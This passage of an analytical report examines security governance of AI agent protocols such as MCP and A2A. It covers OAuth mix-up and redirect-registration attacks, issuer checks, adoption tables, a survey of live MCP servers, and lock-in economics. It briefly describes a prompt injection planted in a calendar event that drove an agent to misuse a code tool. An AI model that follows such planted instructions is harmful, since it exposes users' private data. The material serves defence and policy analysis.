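Influence at the IETF is still far from equal. One analysis that Bucknall and colleagues cite found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Large companies pay staff to take part full time, and many important protocols came from people at a few firms. Critics also blame a confrontational style of argument for driving away non-profit groups. This is good evidence that open participation doesn't give everyone equal influence, but weaker evidence against the lottery and the recall procedure. Those exist to make leaders replaceable and don't spread out the drafting work, so a company could write a third of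 the drafts and still be unable to keep an unpopular leader in office.

### How one security rule became part of MCP

SEP-2468, a proposal that became part of the July 2026 revision, shows these roles at work. It deals with the mix-up attack, a weakness that OAuth experts have known about since 2016. Suppose a user wants to connect an assistant to the company's payroll service:

1. An attacker has set up an authorization server with a name much like the payroll service's, and the user picks it by mistake. The client notes that it is waiting for a reply from the attacker's server.
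2. The attacker's server redirects the user's browser to the real payroll sign-in page.
3. The user sees the expected page and approves. The payroll service's authorization server sends the client a one-time code, which the client can exchange for an access token.
4. The client thinks the code came from the attacker's server, so it sends the code there. The attacker exchanges it at the real service for a token that opens the payroll data.

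Neither the user nor the payroll service detects anything unusual. In *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, a talk to MCP developers, Lauber argued that the protocol is especially exposed to these attacks because its clients connect to many authorization servers, which often aren't known in advance.

*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, had already given the IETF a remedy. It defined a value called "iss" (issuer) that an authorization server includes in its reply to identify itself. In the example, the client would check the reply for the attacker's name, find the payroll service's instead, and stop before sending the code anywhere.

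Pressure for the change came from outside the core group, including a public request on MCP's issue tracker to make issuer validation mandatory. In *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* (2026), the security researcher felixbillieres described reporting a related attack to Anthropic, which confirmed that it would work and closed the report as a duplicate of that request. Emily Lauber, an identity product manager at Microsoft who led the working group on the problem, wrote the formal proposal on 25 March 2026. Paul Carleton, a core maintainer, sponsored it, and the reviewers included Delimarsky, one of the two leads.

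Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, compared the issuer value with the other standard defence, in which the client uses a different return address for each authorization server. That defence requires no change to the servers. But MCP recommends that clients identify themselves with a fixed public document, which can't list a separate address for every server a client might later use. Lauber also rejected a new MCP-specific field, because OAuth developers already had tools for the existing one.

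The remaining obstacle was that many authorization servers do not send the value. Lauber's proposal therefore put a SHOULD on the servers and a MUST on the clients, with these results:

| Issuer value in the reply | Has the expected server announced that it sends one? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the expected server | Yes or no | Continues |
| Names a different server | Yes or no | Stops |
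| Missing | Yes | Stops |
| Missing | No | Continues |

So the client must check the value when it is present and also detect when an announced value is missing. The last row leaves a gap that even a perfect client can't close. During an attack, the "expected server" is the attacker's, and an attacker will not announce that it sends the value. If the payroll service's authorization server doesn't send one either, the client finds no value, has no announcement that one was due, and continues. The MUST on clients therefore protects a service's users only if the service's authorization server follows the SHOULD.

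On the five-step scale, the check is "required", but the protection as a whole depends on something that is only "recommended". That looks like a weakest-common-denominator result, although the least willing parties may not have been involved in the decision. Many authorization servers handle sign-in for all sorts of software, and their operators may have had no part in writing MCP. If the specification had required clients to reject every reply without an issuer value, users would have lost access to any service whose authorization server did not yet send one. The proposal mentions no company that asked for the softer wording, but it is the proposer's own account and might leave out any pressure applied in a meeting.

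Lauber told developers that servers "SHOULD and eventually MUST" send the value, while the more cautious proposal states only that a later release may require it. Neither gives a date. The project thus recommended the value and left a possible requirement for later, much as the theory predicts for a protocol already in wide use, although a single case is weak evidence for the theory.

MCP did take that step quickly. The July revision appeared about four months after Lauber wrote the proposal, whereas the IETF standards in Simcoe's study took about two years on average. The comparison favors MCP because it adopted a mechanism that the IETF had already designed and debated.

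### Is it safer to have a few people in charge?

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leads could favour their own employers' models, block a feature that helps a competitor, or reject a security measure that their employers dislike. They do not claim that any of this has happened, but they object that the community would have no way to remove the people responsible if it did.

Bucknall and colleagues frame the problem with three kinds of legitimacy, which political scientists developed for the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say, output legitimacy on whether the decisions serve them, and throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable. MCP does fairly well on openness, because it develops its specification in public and accepts contributions from anyone. The AAIF's closed top tier and the lack of any way to dismiss MCP's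 leads count against the two bodies. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge the output, so their argument would stand even if every security decision so far had been good.

People often point out that MCP's open-source licence lets anyone unhappy with the protocol copy its text and start a rival. But a rival would need hosts and tools to support it, and most of the companies large enough to get it started already back MCP through the AAIF. Being able to start a rival also doesn't help people who are affected by the protocol but never contribute to it, such as customers whose data is in a payroll database.

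The argument for concentrating power in MCP's leads is that they do not need the consent of the least willing company. They can appoint core maintainers who take security seriously and veto a proposal to weaken a requirement from MUST to SHOULD. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may help security, or even be necessary for it. The AAIF's temporary veto for project contributors, however, can only prevent changes, so it protects the present structure whether or not that structure is producing strong controls.

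The leads control the text of the specification but not the products that use it, a limit that SEP-2468 ran into with authorization servers. The argument also depends on the leads wanting stronger controls than the committee would choose, because a few people who can impose a control can just as easily refuse one. When OX Security reported that MCP's development kits would run an unchecked launch command, one suggested fix would have allowed clients to start only verified servers. Anthropic answered that this was the host developer's responsibility, and that answer became part of MCP's security policy. There were serious engineering reasons against the fix, but the community had no vote on whether they were good enough.

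Speed and accountability are also easier to combine than the two positions suggest. PyTorch's lead can settle disputes quickly, and its core maintainers can remove a lead who handles disputes badly. MCP could copy the removal rule without slowing security decisions. It would also have to protect its core maintainers, since a lead facing a removal vote could otherwise dismiss them first. Under the present rules, only Soria Parra or Delimarsky could propose such a change.

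## Which controls have agent protocols adopted, and do deployed systems follow them?

The argument for leaving MCP under the control of a small group depends on the quality of that group's work. MCP has had five revisions so far, each named by its date. The table shows where the main controls in each revision fall on the five-step scale. "Conditional" marks a MUST or SHOULD that applies only to developers who choose to support authorization.

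| Control | 2024-11-05 | 2025-03-26 | 2025-06-18 | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying who wrote a tool | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Distrusting a tool's labels unless the server is trusted | No labels yet | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Signing in to a remote server through OAuth | Absent | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible |
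| Refusing an invalid or expired token | Absent | Conditional MUST | Conditional MUST | Conditional MUST | Conditional MUST |
| Limiting a token to one server | Absent | Absent | Conditional MUST | Conditional MUST | Conditional MUST |
| Asking only for the permissions needed | Absent | Expressible | Expressible | Conditional SHOULD | Conditional SHOULD |
| Letting a person refuse a tool call | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
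| Letting a server put a question to the user | Absent | Absent | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible |
| Sending log messages in a shared format | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible, but deprecated |
| Cancelling a call | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible |

On a strict reading, every "conditional" entry is only "expressible". Sandboxing has no row because it happens on the machine that runs the server, outside the exchange of messages. The logging row covers only messages between products. The first revision of Model Context Protocol also recommended that clients keep their own logs of tool use, which a company can do without a shared format.

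Almost all the changes to MCP's controls concern authorization. The second revision added a full authorization procedure where there had been none, and later revisions tightened it. Controls for human involvement, record-keeping and stopping an agent have changed much less. This fits the prediction that controls protecting the company that installs them are adopted before controls that mostly protect outsiders. Authorization may also have been easier to add, because OAuth already existed and MCP only had to adopt it.

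No revision of Model Context Protocol lets a client verify who wrote a tool. Server names may not be unique, and the protocol advises clients not to rely on them. If two connected servers each offer a tool called "search", the client SHOULD tell them apart, for example with a prefix. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) treat the missing identity check as a measurable risk and test how often an agent runs the wrong server's tool under different rules for choosing between servers.

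The MCP specification marked authorization OPTIONAL in the revision that introduced it (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and still does in July 2026. IntuitionLabs correctly describes authorization as optional, while *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth 2.1 as mandatory from March 2025.

Developers can also choose whether to follow MCP's authorization procedure. A remote server that supports authorization SHOULD follow it, so one that checks a fixed key instead departs from a recommendation but violates no MUST. The rule that Zhou and colleagues have in mind, that the procedure must use OAuth 2.1, applies only to developers who choose both to support authorization and to follow MCP's procedure.

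Beyond a small required base, Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers implement whichever components their application needs, so making authorization optional was not necessarily a concession to reluctant companies. But this flexibility also means that two organisations can both comply with MCP and still enforce access rules that do not work together. IntuitionLabs quotes a May 2026 information sheet in which the US National Security Agency pointed out that MCP cannot exchange role-based permissions, such as "accountants may read payroll", when a connection starts.

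### How authorization became stricter

The March 2025 rules already required PKCE, a defence against stolen sign-in codes. The client generates a random secret and sends a scrambled version of it with the sign-in request. When the client exchanges its one-time code for a token, it also sends the original secret, which the authorization server checks against the scrambled version. A thief who intercepts the code does not have the secret, so they cannot exchange the code for a token.

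Those rules left another hole. Suppose an assistant connects to a company's payroll server and to a recipe server run by an attacker, and both accept tokens from the same authorization server. The client sends the recipe server a token, and the attacker tries it on payroll. If nothing in the token limits it to recipes, it may work. Model Context Protocol (2025) closed the hole in the June revision with three rules:

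1. The client names the server it wants to reach, both when it requests sign-in and when it requests the token.
2. A server rejects any token that it cannot confirm was meant for it.
3. A server never forwards the client's token to another service. If it needs to call one, it obtains a separate token.

The client has to name the server even if the authorization server ignores the name. If it does ignore the name, the payroll server should refuse the connection because it cannot confirm the token. The issuer check from SEP-2468 is weaker in this respect, because an authorization server that has not adopted it leaves a gap that nobody notices.

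The June revision also made user consent a MUST in one case. Some MCP servers are proxies, which pass requests on to an outside service such as a document store and identify themselves to it with a single fixed ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service might not ask for approval again. An attacker can then register a client with the proxy, trick the user into opening a sign-in link, and gain access to the user's documents without the user seeing an approval prompt. These proxies must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before contacting the outside service.

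Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the proxy to keep a list of approved clients for each user, check it before each sign-in and store the user's decisions securely. This guidance was published as part of the specification in November 2025, but the July 2026 authorization page links to it among the tutorials, so it is less certain that its MUSTs are binding.

The November revision dealt with excessive permissions. When a server refuses a request and names the permissions required, the client SHOULD ask for only those. If the server names none, the client asks for everything on the server's published list, which developers are meant to keep short. Under Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules, a client that needs a broader token requests its old permissions along with the new ones, so that it does not lose access partway through a job. Permissions therefore accumulate,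 and an agent that runs for months could end up with far more access than its current task needs.

Besides adding the issuer check, the July revision barred clients from reusing their registration with one authorization server at another, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. It also made a recommendation mandatory, so a server may now ask the user something only while it is handling a request from that user's client. Every such question then traces back to something the user or the agent started, Model Context Protocol explained in the release notes.

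### Why is human approval still only recommended?

The rule that there SHOULD always be a person able to deny a tool call has not changed since Anthropic wrote it. The 2026 overview also keeps the lowercase, non-binding "must" on user consent from Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024).

One possible explanation is that companies resist a control that would limit their products, as weakest-common-denominator theory predicts. Another is that approval belongs to the application, where a protocol cannot enforce it. MCP's maintainers give the second explanation in the Model Context Protocol overview, which says that the protocol cannot enforce its consent principles and recommends that developers build consent into their applications.

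This argument has some merit. A server cannot verify whether a person approved a call, and a host could even answer a server's confirmation request automatically. The host is also the only participant with information about everything an agent can do in a session, and the risk often depends on how those capabilities combine.

In a March post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an attack that used a Google Calendar event with hidden instructions, a server that let the agent read the calendar and a tool for running code. The calendar server had no way to detect that the code tool was there. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

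Yet MCP often uses MUST for behavior that no message reveals. Clients MUST store tokens securely and MUST distrust labels from unknown servers, and nobody at the other end of the connection can check either. The rule for proxies even requires them to ask a person a question. So difficulty of enforcement alone cannot explain why human approval is a SHOULD. Outsiders could also test for approval by connecting a host to a dummy server, having the agent try to delete a file and seeing whether a person gets the chance to refuse.

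A better engineering reason is that not every call needs a prompt, and users who are prompted constantly would soon start clicking "yes" without reading. MCP could avoid most of this problem by requiring approval only for destructive actions, but the host would then need a way to identify them.

Since March 2025, servers have been able to give their tools four yes-or-no labels, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. The labels are hints, because a hostile server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only.

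When MCP's developers first discussed the labels, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The group compromised by keeping the labels and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The theory predicts this kind of non-binding result for a disputed control, but the objections recorded in the post were about whether the labels would be useful, not about the burden on products.

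The same post contains some evidence of resistance. One camp of MCP users builds autonomous agents, regards confirmations as friction and relies on sandboxing. The other, made up of large companies, wants more labels than exist. By March the community had filed five proposals for new labels or related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one, on trust and sensitive data, after running into gaps in their own products. They wanted a more detailed way to describe risk, but clients may ignore labels, so a new label would not commit any client to prompting the user.

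Anthropic wrote the SHOULD before any competitor had adopted MCP, so it cannot have come from bargaining between members. Resistance to a stricter rule could explain only why the SHOULD has never become a MUST. A general fear of disrupting existing products is not enough to explain that, because the July 2026 revision broke compatibility to make servers easier to run at scale.

A formal proposal to require approval for a narrow class of actions, with a working test, would help distinguish between the explanations. If enforcement is the main obstacle, opposition should fade once the test works. If companies are protecting their products, opposition should continue and come mainly from maintainers whose employers sell agents that run unattended. Drafts, comments and votes would show which of these happened. Existing products are also evidence, since a company whose product already asks before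 every deletion would lose very little if approval became a MUST. Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool labels lists how the labels relate to human approval as an open question, so it could consider a proposal of this kind.

For now, the enforcement explanation looks weak, because MCP requires other things it cannot enforce. But this does not establish resistance, since engineers who thought that tools differ too much for one rule would have written the same sentence.

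### A2A and three other protocols

A2A looks similar where a comparison is possible. It at least lets agents authenticate each other through OAuth, as Anbiaee and colleagues describe. The main source on human control, *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), examined version 1.0.1 of A2A, released in May 2026, and found no mechanism for referring a decision to a person under set conditions. An agent can send a task to another agent that has a person behind it, but no rule determines when it should.

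A2A therefore either lacks human approval or, at most, makes it expressible by letting agents pass on a user's instructions during a task. Logging is expressible, and an optional Traceability feature adds shared identifiers that let an operator follow a task from one agent to the next.

Kang and Diponegoro compared five protocols on six capabilities: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, human escalation and audit. They gave a protocol two points for full support of a capability and one for partial support.

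| Protocol | Main purpose | Human escalation | Audit | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Handing tasks to other agents | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| ACP, from IBM | Structured messages and negotiation | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| ERC-8004, a draft for the Ethereum blockchain | Recording which agents to trust | Absent | Partial | 2 |

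The scores measure how well a protocol supports collective decisions by agents, which is only partly a matter of safety, so they are less alarming than they look. In Kang and Diponegoro's example, five agents judge whether a system design meets compliance rules. They challenge each other's claims, cast sealed votes and record minority views, and a vice-president takes over if average confidence falls below 0.6. An assistant that cleans up a customer database would not need the voting. Authentication and authorization, on which MCP's developers have done the most work, do not count toward the scores.

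Only human escalation and audit overlap with the safety controls considered here, and they are judged by different criteria. MCP's feature for asking the user a question scores zero under human escalation, because it requests input during a tool call and does not refer a group's decision to someone in charge. A prompt that stopped an agent from deleting customer records would also score zero.

The audit result carries over better. Kang and Diponegoro looked for tamper-evident logs from which an investigator could reconstruct a decision, and none of the five protocols had been designed to produce them. ERC-8004 received its point because of the blockchain it runs on. The comparison predates MCP's July 2026 revision, but that revision's shared names for trace data would not change the result because they don't stop a company from altering its own logs.

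### Official but optional

A2A's Traceability feature is an extension, an optional addition to the protocol. Kang and Diponegoro note that extensions can add requirements as well as messages, so an extension could cover human escalation, but they found none that did.

MCP gained a formal process for extensions in July 2026. Each extension has its own identifier, maintainers and version numbers, and can progress from experimental to official without entering the core specification. The client and server each declare which extensions they support, and an extension takes effect only if both support it.

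In the earlier example of five firms, the firm that wanted a safety control of strength 9 had to persuade the firm that wanted 2. With an extension, it can write a rule of strength 9 with any firms that agree and test it on real products. But the control works only when both the agent and the product it connects to support it. Even an extension made up entirely of MUSTs is still only "expressible" on the scale. A large customer could change that by refusing to buy products without the extension.

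Extensions may also make it easier to leave some disputes unsettled. According to Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles*, MCP should have one way to solve each problem, and core maintainers cite this principle when they accept or reject proposals. The principle discourages the kind of compromise that put two rival protocols into the V.42 modem standard. But two camps that disagree about approval prompts could each write an extension without either having to give way.

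The Tasks feature, for long-running jobs, has already moved out of the core specification. It entered the November 2025 revision as an experiment and became an official extension in July 2026, after production use had led to a redesign. The command for cancelling these jobs moved with it. Developers did not have to support the experimental version either, so the move hardly weakened safety. But because the extension is optional, a client still cannot count on being able to stop a long job on every server that follows the core specification.

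MCP Apps, the other official extension in the July release, is a more promising model. It lets a server display its own forms and buttons inside the host. The host runs this interface in a sandbox, and any action that starts there goes through the same consent and audit steps as an ordinary tool call. A company that wants the feature has to accept these controls, an incentive that an extension containing only a control lacks.

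### What researchers found on 7,973 live servers

None of this shows whether anybody follows the rules. In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues looked for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services. They searched for headers and text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They then used a script to send each address MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 servers that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

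| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server in the top row may comply fully with MCP's authorization rules, because authorization is optional. The separate rule that servers must have "proper access controls" adds little, since a public weather service may properly have none. The servers with fixed keys also violate no MUST requirement.

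Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database its owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. So 40.55% is a good estimate of how many indexed servers lack authentication, but not of how many put somebody at risk.

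The researchers then tested 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers for OAuth flaws. They started with the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration of new clients, which the tests needed, and removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no sign-in, 573 they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally.

The researchers connected to each server with the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code, recorded the traffic and reconstructed the sign-in from first request to token. Some flaws were visible in the recording. To find others, they altered a request, for example by substituting their own return address, and checked whether the server accepted it. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

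The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. (Their counts for each type of flaw add up to slightly more, 335.) All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The study led to nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The table compares five of the nine types of flaw with what MCP's text required.

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 | What MCP's text required |
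|---|---|---|
| A new client can register any return address | 114 | Only that the address be local or use HTTPS |
| Sign-in works without PKCE or with a weakened form | 81 | PKCE a MUST for clients; for authorization servers, only through the duty to implement OAuth 2.1 |
| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 | A SHOULD on extra warnings for local addresses |
| Sign-in accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 | An explicit MUST against it |
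| The value that guards against forged sign-ins is missing or guessable | 3 | A SHOULD for clients |

The most common flaw breaks no explicit MCP rule. An attacker registers a client with their own return address and sends the victim a sign-in link. When the victim approves, the server sends the attacker an authorization code that gives access to the victim's account. MCP requires the authorization server to check that the return address matches the registered one, but the attack passes this check because the attacker registered the address. This is more a weakness in the standard than a failure to follow it, and MCP has since deprecated this kind of registration.

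By contrast, the 28 servers that accepted a different return address broke an explicit MUST, and 15 of them accepted an entirely different domain. Far fewer servers broke this requirement than lacked full PKCE protection, but this is weak evidence that clear requirements work. The anti-forgery value in the last row is only recommended, yet servers nearly always handled it correctly. Developers may have known about some of these mistakes for longer. Comparing the same servers before and after a SHOULD became a MUST would provide much better evidence.

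Compliance with OAuth is also poor outside agent systems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of OAuth in general, which found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 sign-in providers. PKCE could be weakened at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers.

The study supports the conclusion that serious flaws are common among publicly reachable MCP servers with open registration, but its finding that all 119 tested servers had flaws does not extend to MCP as a whole. The 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, and all of them allow automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs. Among the servers the researchers could not test, 316 had strict company access controls and were probably better protected. Search engines also miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. The survey leaves out programs on users' own computers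 and gives a student's demonstration the same weight as a service with a million users.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only what was needed to connect and left out the security checks, while the specification kept changing. This matches the economic argument that a voluntary standard is self-enforcing only where products need it to connect. Developers repair a broken sign-in because users complain, but nobody notices that PKCE is missing if sign-in works without it.

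### What conformance tests can enforce

Tests can add some of the missing pressure to comply. MCP has a conformance suite, a collection of test scenarios with known correct outcomes. For instance, a scenario for the rule on tokens could send a server a token meant for a different server and check that the server rejects it. Under a policy introduced with the July 2026 revision, a proposal to change the standard cannot become final until the suite contains a matching scenario. A new MUST can therefore be "required and tested" from the start, at least for software that is run against the suite.

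That software is mainly MCP's official development kits (SDKs). In November 2025, MCP introduced a grading system that assigns each kit a tier based on which features it supports and how well its developers maintain it. Results from the suite now make up part of the score. For the July revision, the maintainers published a release candidate ten weeks early and expected every top-tier kit to support it within those ten weeks.

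Grading the kits is efficient because so many products use them. A developer who updates to a kit that checks the issuer gets the check without reading the rule. Fixing one popular kit could improve more products than adding a sentence to the specification.

But a kit can score well even when products built with it would not, because a developer can write their own code, stay on an old version or leave authorization switched off. Tests of the kits also don't cover most of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues reported, because the authorization server largely handles registration, PKCE enforcement and consent pages. That server often comes from another company and may not use MCP's kits at all.

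The policy also applies only to new proposals, so an older MUST gets a test only when somebody chooses to write one. It favours controls that are visible in messages. A rule as vague as "proper access controls" would be hard to get passed, which is an improvement. A rule that every host must let a person refuse a deletion would also be hard to get passed, because a tester would have to operate the host's buttons as well as read its messages. Zhou and colleagues did this kind of work by hand when they inspected consent pages, so it is feasible, but it takes far more work than running a script, and a suite that grades kits would not cover it.

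## Does the first protocol to spread win, and can its weaknesses be repaired?

Conformance tests mostly affect new rules and new software, but many systems already run some version of MCP (its installed base). Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach as many hosts. If part of MCP's design proves unsafe, either the people who run those servers must change them or users must move to a better protocol. Economists disagree about how readily users move, and internet operators have often taken decades to change.

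### How an early lead can decide the contest

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which two technologies each improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, and half prefer each technology. At first they follow their preferences, but if by chance enough early adopters prefer the same technology, its lead outweighs the other group's preference and everyone who arrives later chooses it. Arthur proved that this eventually happens, and that the order of arrival can determine which technology wins (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*).

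An example with invented numbers shows how much a head start matters. Half of all developers prefer protocol A by one point, and half prefer protocol B by one point. Each existing adopter adds 0.1 points to a protocol's value, and developers who value the two equally pick the leader. Once A leads by ten developers, those who prefer B choose A too, so its lead can only grow. If neither protocol has a head start, one of them reaches a ten-developer lead after 100 developers have chosen, on average.

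If B becomes half a point better for everyone, A's fans switch as soon as B leads by 5, while B's fans switch only when A leads by 15. The table shows the probability that A wins.

| A's head start | A and B equally good | B half a point better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 5 developers | 75% | 50% |
| 10 developers | 100% | 75% |
| 15 developers | 100% | 100% |

With a head start of 15, A always wins, although developers would on average be half a point better off with B. B's higher quality still helps it, but only if the developers choosing a protocol benefit from that quality. If B is better because its agents do less harm to outsiders, developers have no self-interested reason to consider that, and the middle column gives the probabilities.

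Arthur also found that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people avoid a technology they expect others to avoid. Ordinary taxes and subsidies, he found, may not easily reverse lock-in. The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The layout therefore outlived the mechanical problems of early typewriters that had shaped it.

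In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked when firms would leave an established standard for a better one. They showed that if firms have the same preferences and know it, they will all switch whenever switching benefits them. If each firm is unsure how keen the others are, all of them may keep the old standard even though all would gain from switching, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. This can happen because a firm may be willing to follow others but not keen enough to go first.

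*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) adds existing users to the problem. When users must switch gradually, the first to do so suffer most from incompatibility, because nearly everyone else is still on the old standard. This can prevent a worthwhile switch. The opposite failure, excess momentum, can occur because newcomers who choose the new standard ignore the harm to users left on the old one. Announcing a product in advance can also be critical to the outcome, because some users will wait for it.

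### How often do inferior designs last?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think lasting lock-in to inferior designs is much rarer than these models suggest. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise their position, markets typically settle on the best available technology as long as the benefits of switching exceed the costs.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence that August Dvorak's rival keyboard was faster than QWERTY. The US Navy trial that favoured it was poorly documented, and Dvorak himself had probably been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the other standard example, the VHS videotape format's victory over Betamax. IIASA, the research institute that published an early version of Arthur's paper, describes Betamax as technologically better,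 but VHS tapes recorded for longer, which many buyers cared about more.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that an inferior design isn't always worth replacing. If switching would cost $10 million and save $8 million, staying is the right choice. If switching is worthwhile, the owner of the better technology can profit by helping users switch, for instance with low introductory prices.

This is a good reason to doubt that inferior keyboards or tape formats survive for long, but it is less reassuring about safety controls. People who bought video recorders could see the picture and knew how long the tape lasted, but people who choose an agent protocol have no similar reason to consider the harm it does to outsiders. No company can collect the benefit of protecting those outsiders either, so none can recover the cost of paying users to switch.

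Farrell and Simcoe say the historical dispute is hard to resolve because researchers would need cases in which chance gave an early lead to a clearly worse technology. They add that markets may choose the right standard but adopt it at the wrong time. For example, uncertainty appears to have delayed purchases when companies fought over the standard for 56K modems.

### What two standards wars selected for

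In the 1980s, two families of protocols competed to connect the world's computers. The US Defense Department funded the research that produced TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. The International Organization for Standardization and the international committee for telephone and telegraph systems developed the other, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). According to Bucknall and colleagues, OSI had the backing of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers such as IBM.

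TCP/IP had users and working software, and by the early 1990s many OSI committees were organising their work by email over it. The IETF expected a proposal to come with a working implementation, while OSI's committees tried to complete their specifications before anyone built products. Those committees also had to reconcile the interests of many national delegations, which made the specifications so complex that it was hard to make different companies' products work together.

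Governments tried to help OSI through their purchasing. The US government's OSI profile, GOSIP, became mandatory for new federal network purchases in 1990, and European policy also favoured OSI. But an agency could buy equipment that supported OSI and still run TCP/IP on it, and buying OSI equipment didn't help it reach people who were using TCP/IP. The US dropped the requirement in 1995.

Security seems to have had little effect on the result. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled more than 6,000 computers, thought to be about a tenth of those on the internet. The following year, the researcher Steve Bellovin described serious flaws in TCP/IP, including the lack of any way to verify a message's stated source. The number of users continued to grow rapidly. They may still have cared about security, because OSI offered them few working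 products to switch to. OSI's X.509 certificate format, which websites use to prove their identity, did become central to internet security.

Security had more influence on the contest between HD DVD and Blu-ray, two formats for high-definition film discs. HD DVD players went on sale first, in spring 2006. But Sony built a Blu-ray drive into the PlayStation 3, so everyone who bought the console to play games also owned a Blu-ray player. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD in February 2008, soon after the film studio Warner Bros. decided to release only on Blu-ray.

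Blu-ray and HD DVD both encrypted their discs, but Blu-ray added another layer of copy protection that appealed to studios, particularly Twentieth Century Fox. The extra layer protected the studios, whose films both formats needed. It did nothing for viewers and could stop them copying discs they owned. Sponsors of an agent protocol are likewise likely to compete on a safety control if the people that control protects can withhold something the sponsors need.

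HD DVD and Betamax both reached the market before the formats that beat them, so launching first is not enough to win. In Arthur's model, too, the outcome depends on the size of the lead in adoption. MCP is in a much stronger position than HD DVD ever was, because the main AI companies support it.

### The record of adding security later

Users can also keep a protocol and add security to it. Bucknall and colleagues describe practical and economic obstacles to doing this. The practical ones include the cost of new software, slower performance and the need to keep old systems working. The economic ones arise when the technology works but nobody gains enough by adopting it first. The table gives their four internet examples, with adoption figures as of October 2026.

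| Upgrade | What it adds | Standardised | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption of web traffic and proof of a site's identity | 2000 | Widespread |
| IPv6 | A far larger supply of internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Signatures on replies from the directory that turns site names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Signed records of which network may announce which addresses | 2012 | About 50% coverage |

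IPv6 is only indirect evidence about security, since its main purpose is to deal with a shortage of addresses. But it does show that incompatibility makes switching more expensive for early adopters. A network that moves to IPv6 must still reach everyone who uses the older IPv4, so it has to pay to run both or to translate between them.

DNSSEC requires domain owners to sign their records and the services that look up addresses to check the signatures. Either step does little unless the other is widely adopted. A mistake in signing can also make a site unreachable, so the owner takes an immediate risk for a benefit that depends on others.

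RPKI has a similar problem. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and one network can claim another's addresses, by accident or to intercept traffic. With route-origin validation, a network checks claims against RPKI's signed records and rejects those that don't match. A record helps only where a network checks it, so 50% coverage doesn't mean that networks stop half of all false claims.

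HTTPS is the main success, though it took a long time. The IETF published HTTP 1.0, the web's basic protocol, in 1996 without encryption. Netscape was already developing an encryption layer, and the IETF published a standard for combining the two in 2000. For years, sites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS. Certificates cost money, even experts found them difficult to install, and sites lost very little by not adopting HTTPS.

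Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread:

- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in late 2015, issued certificates at no charge. Its software could also install and renew them automatically, which removed most of the work.
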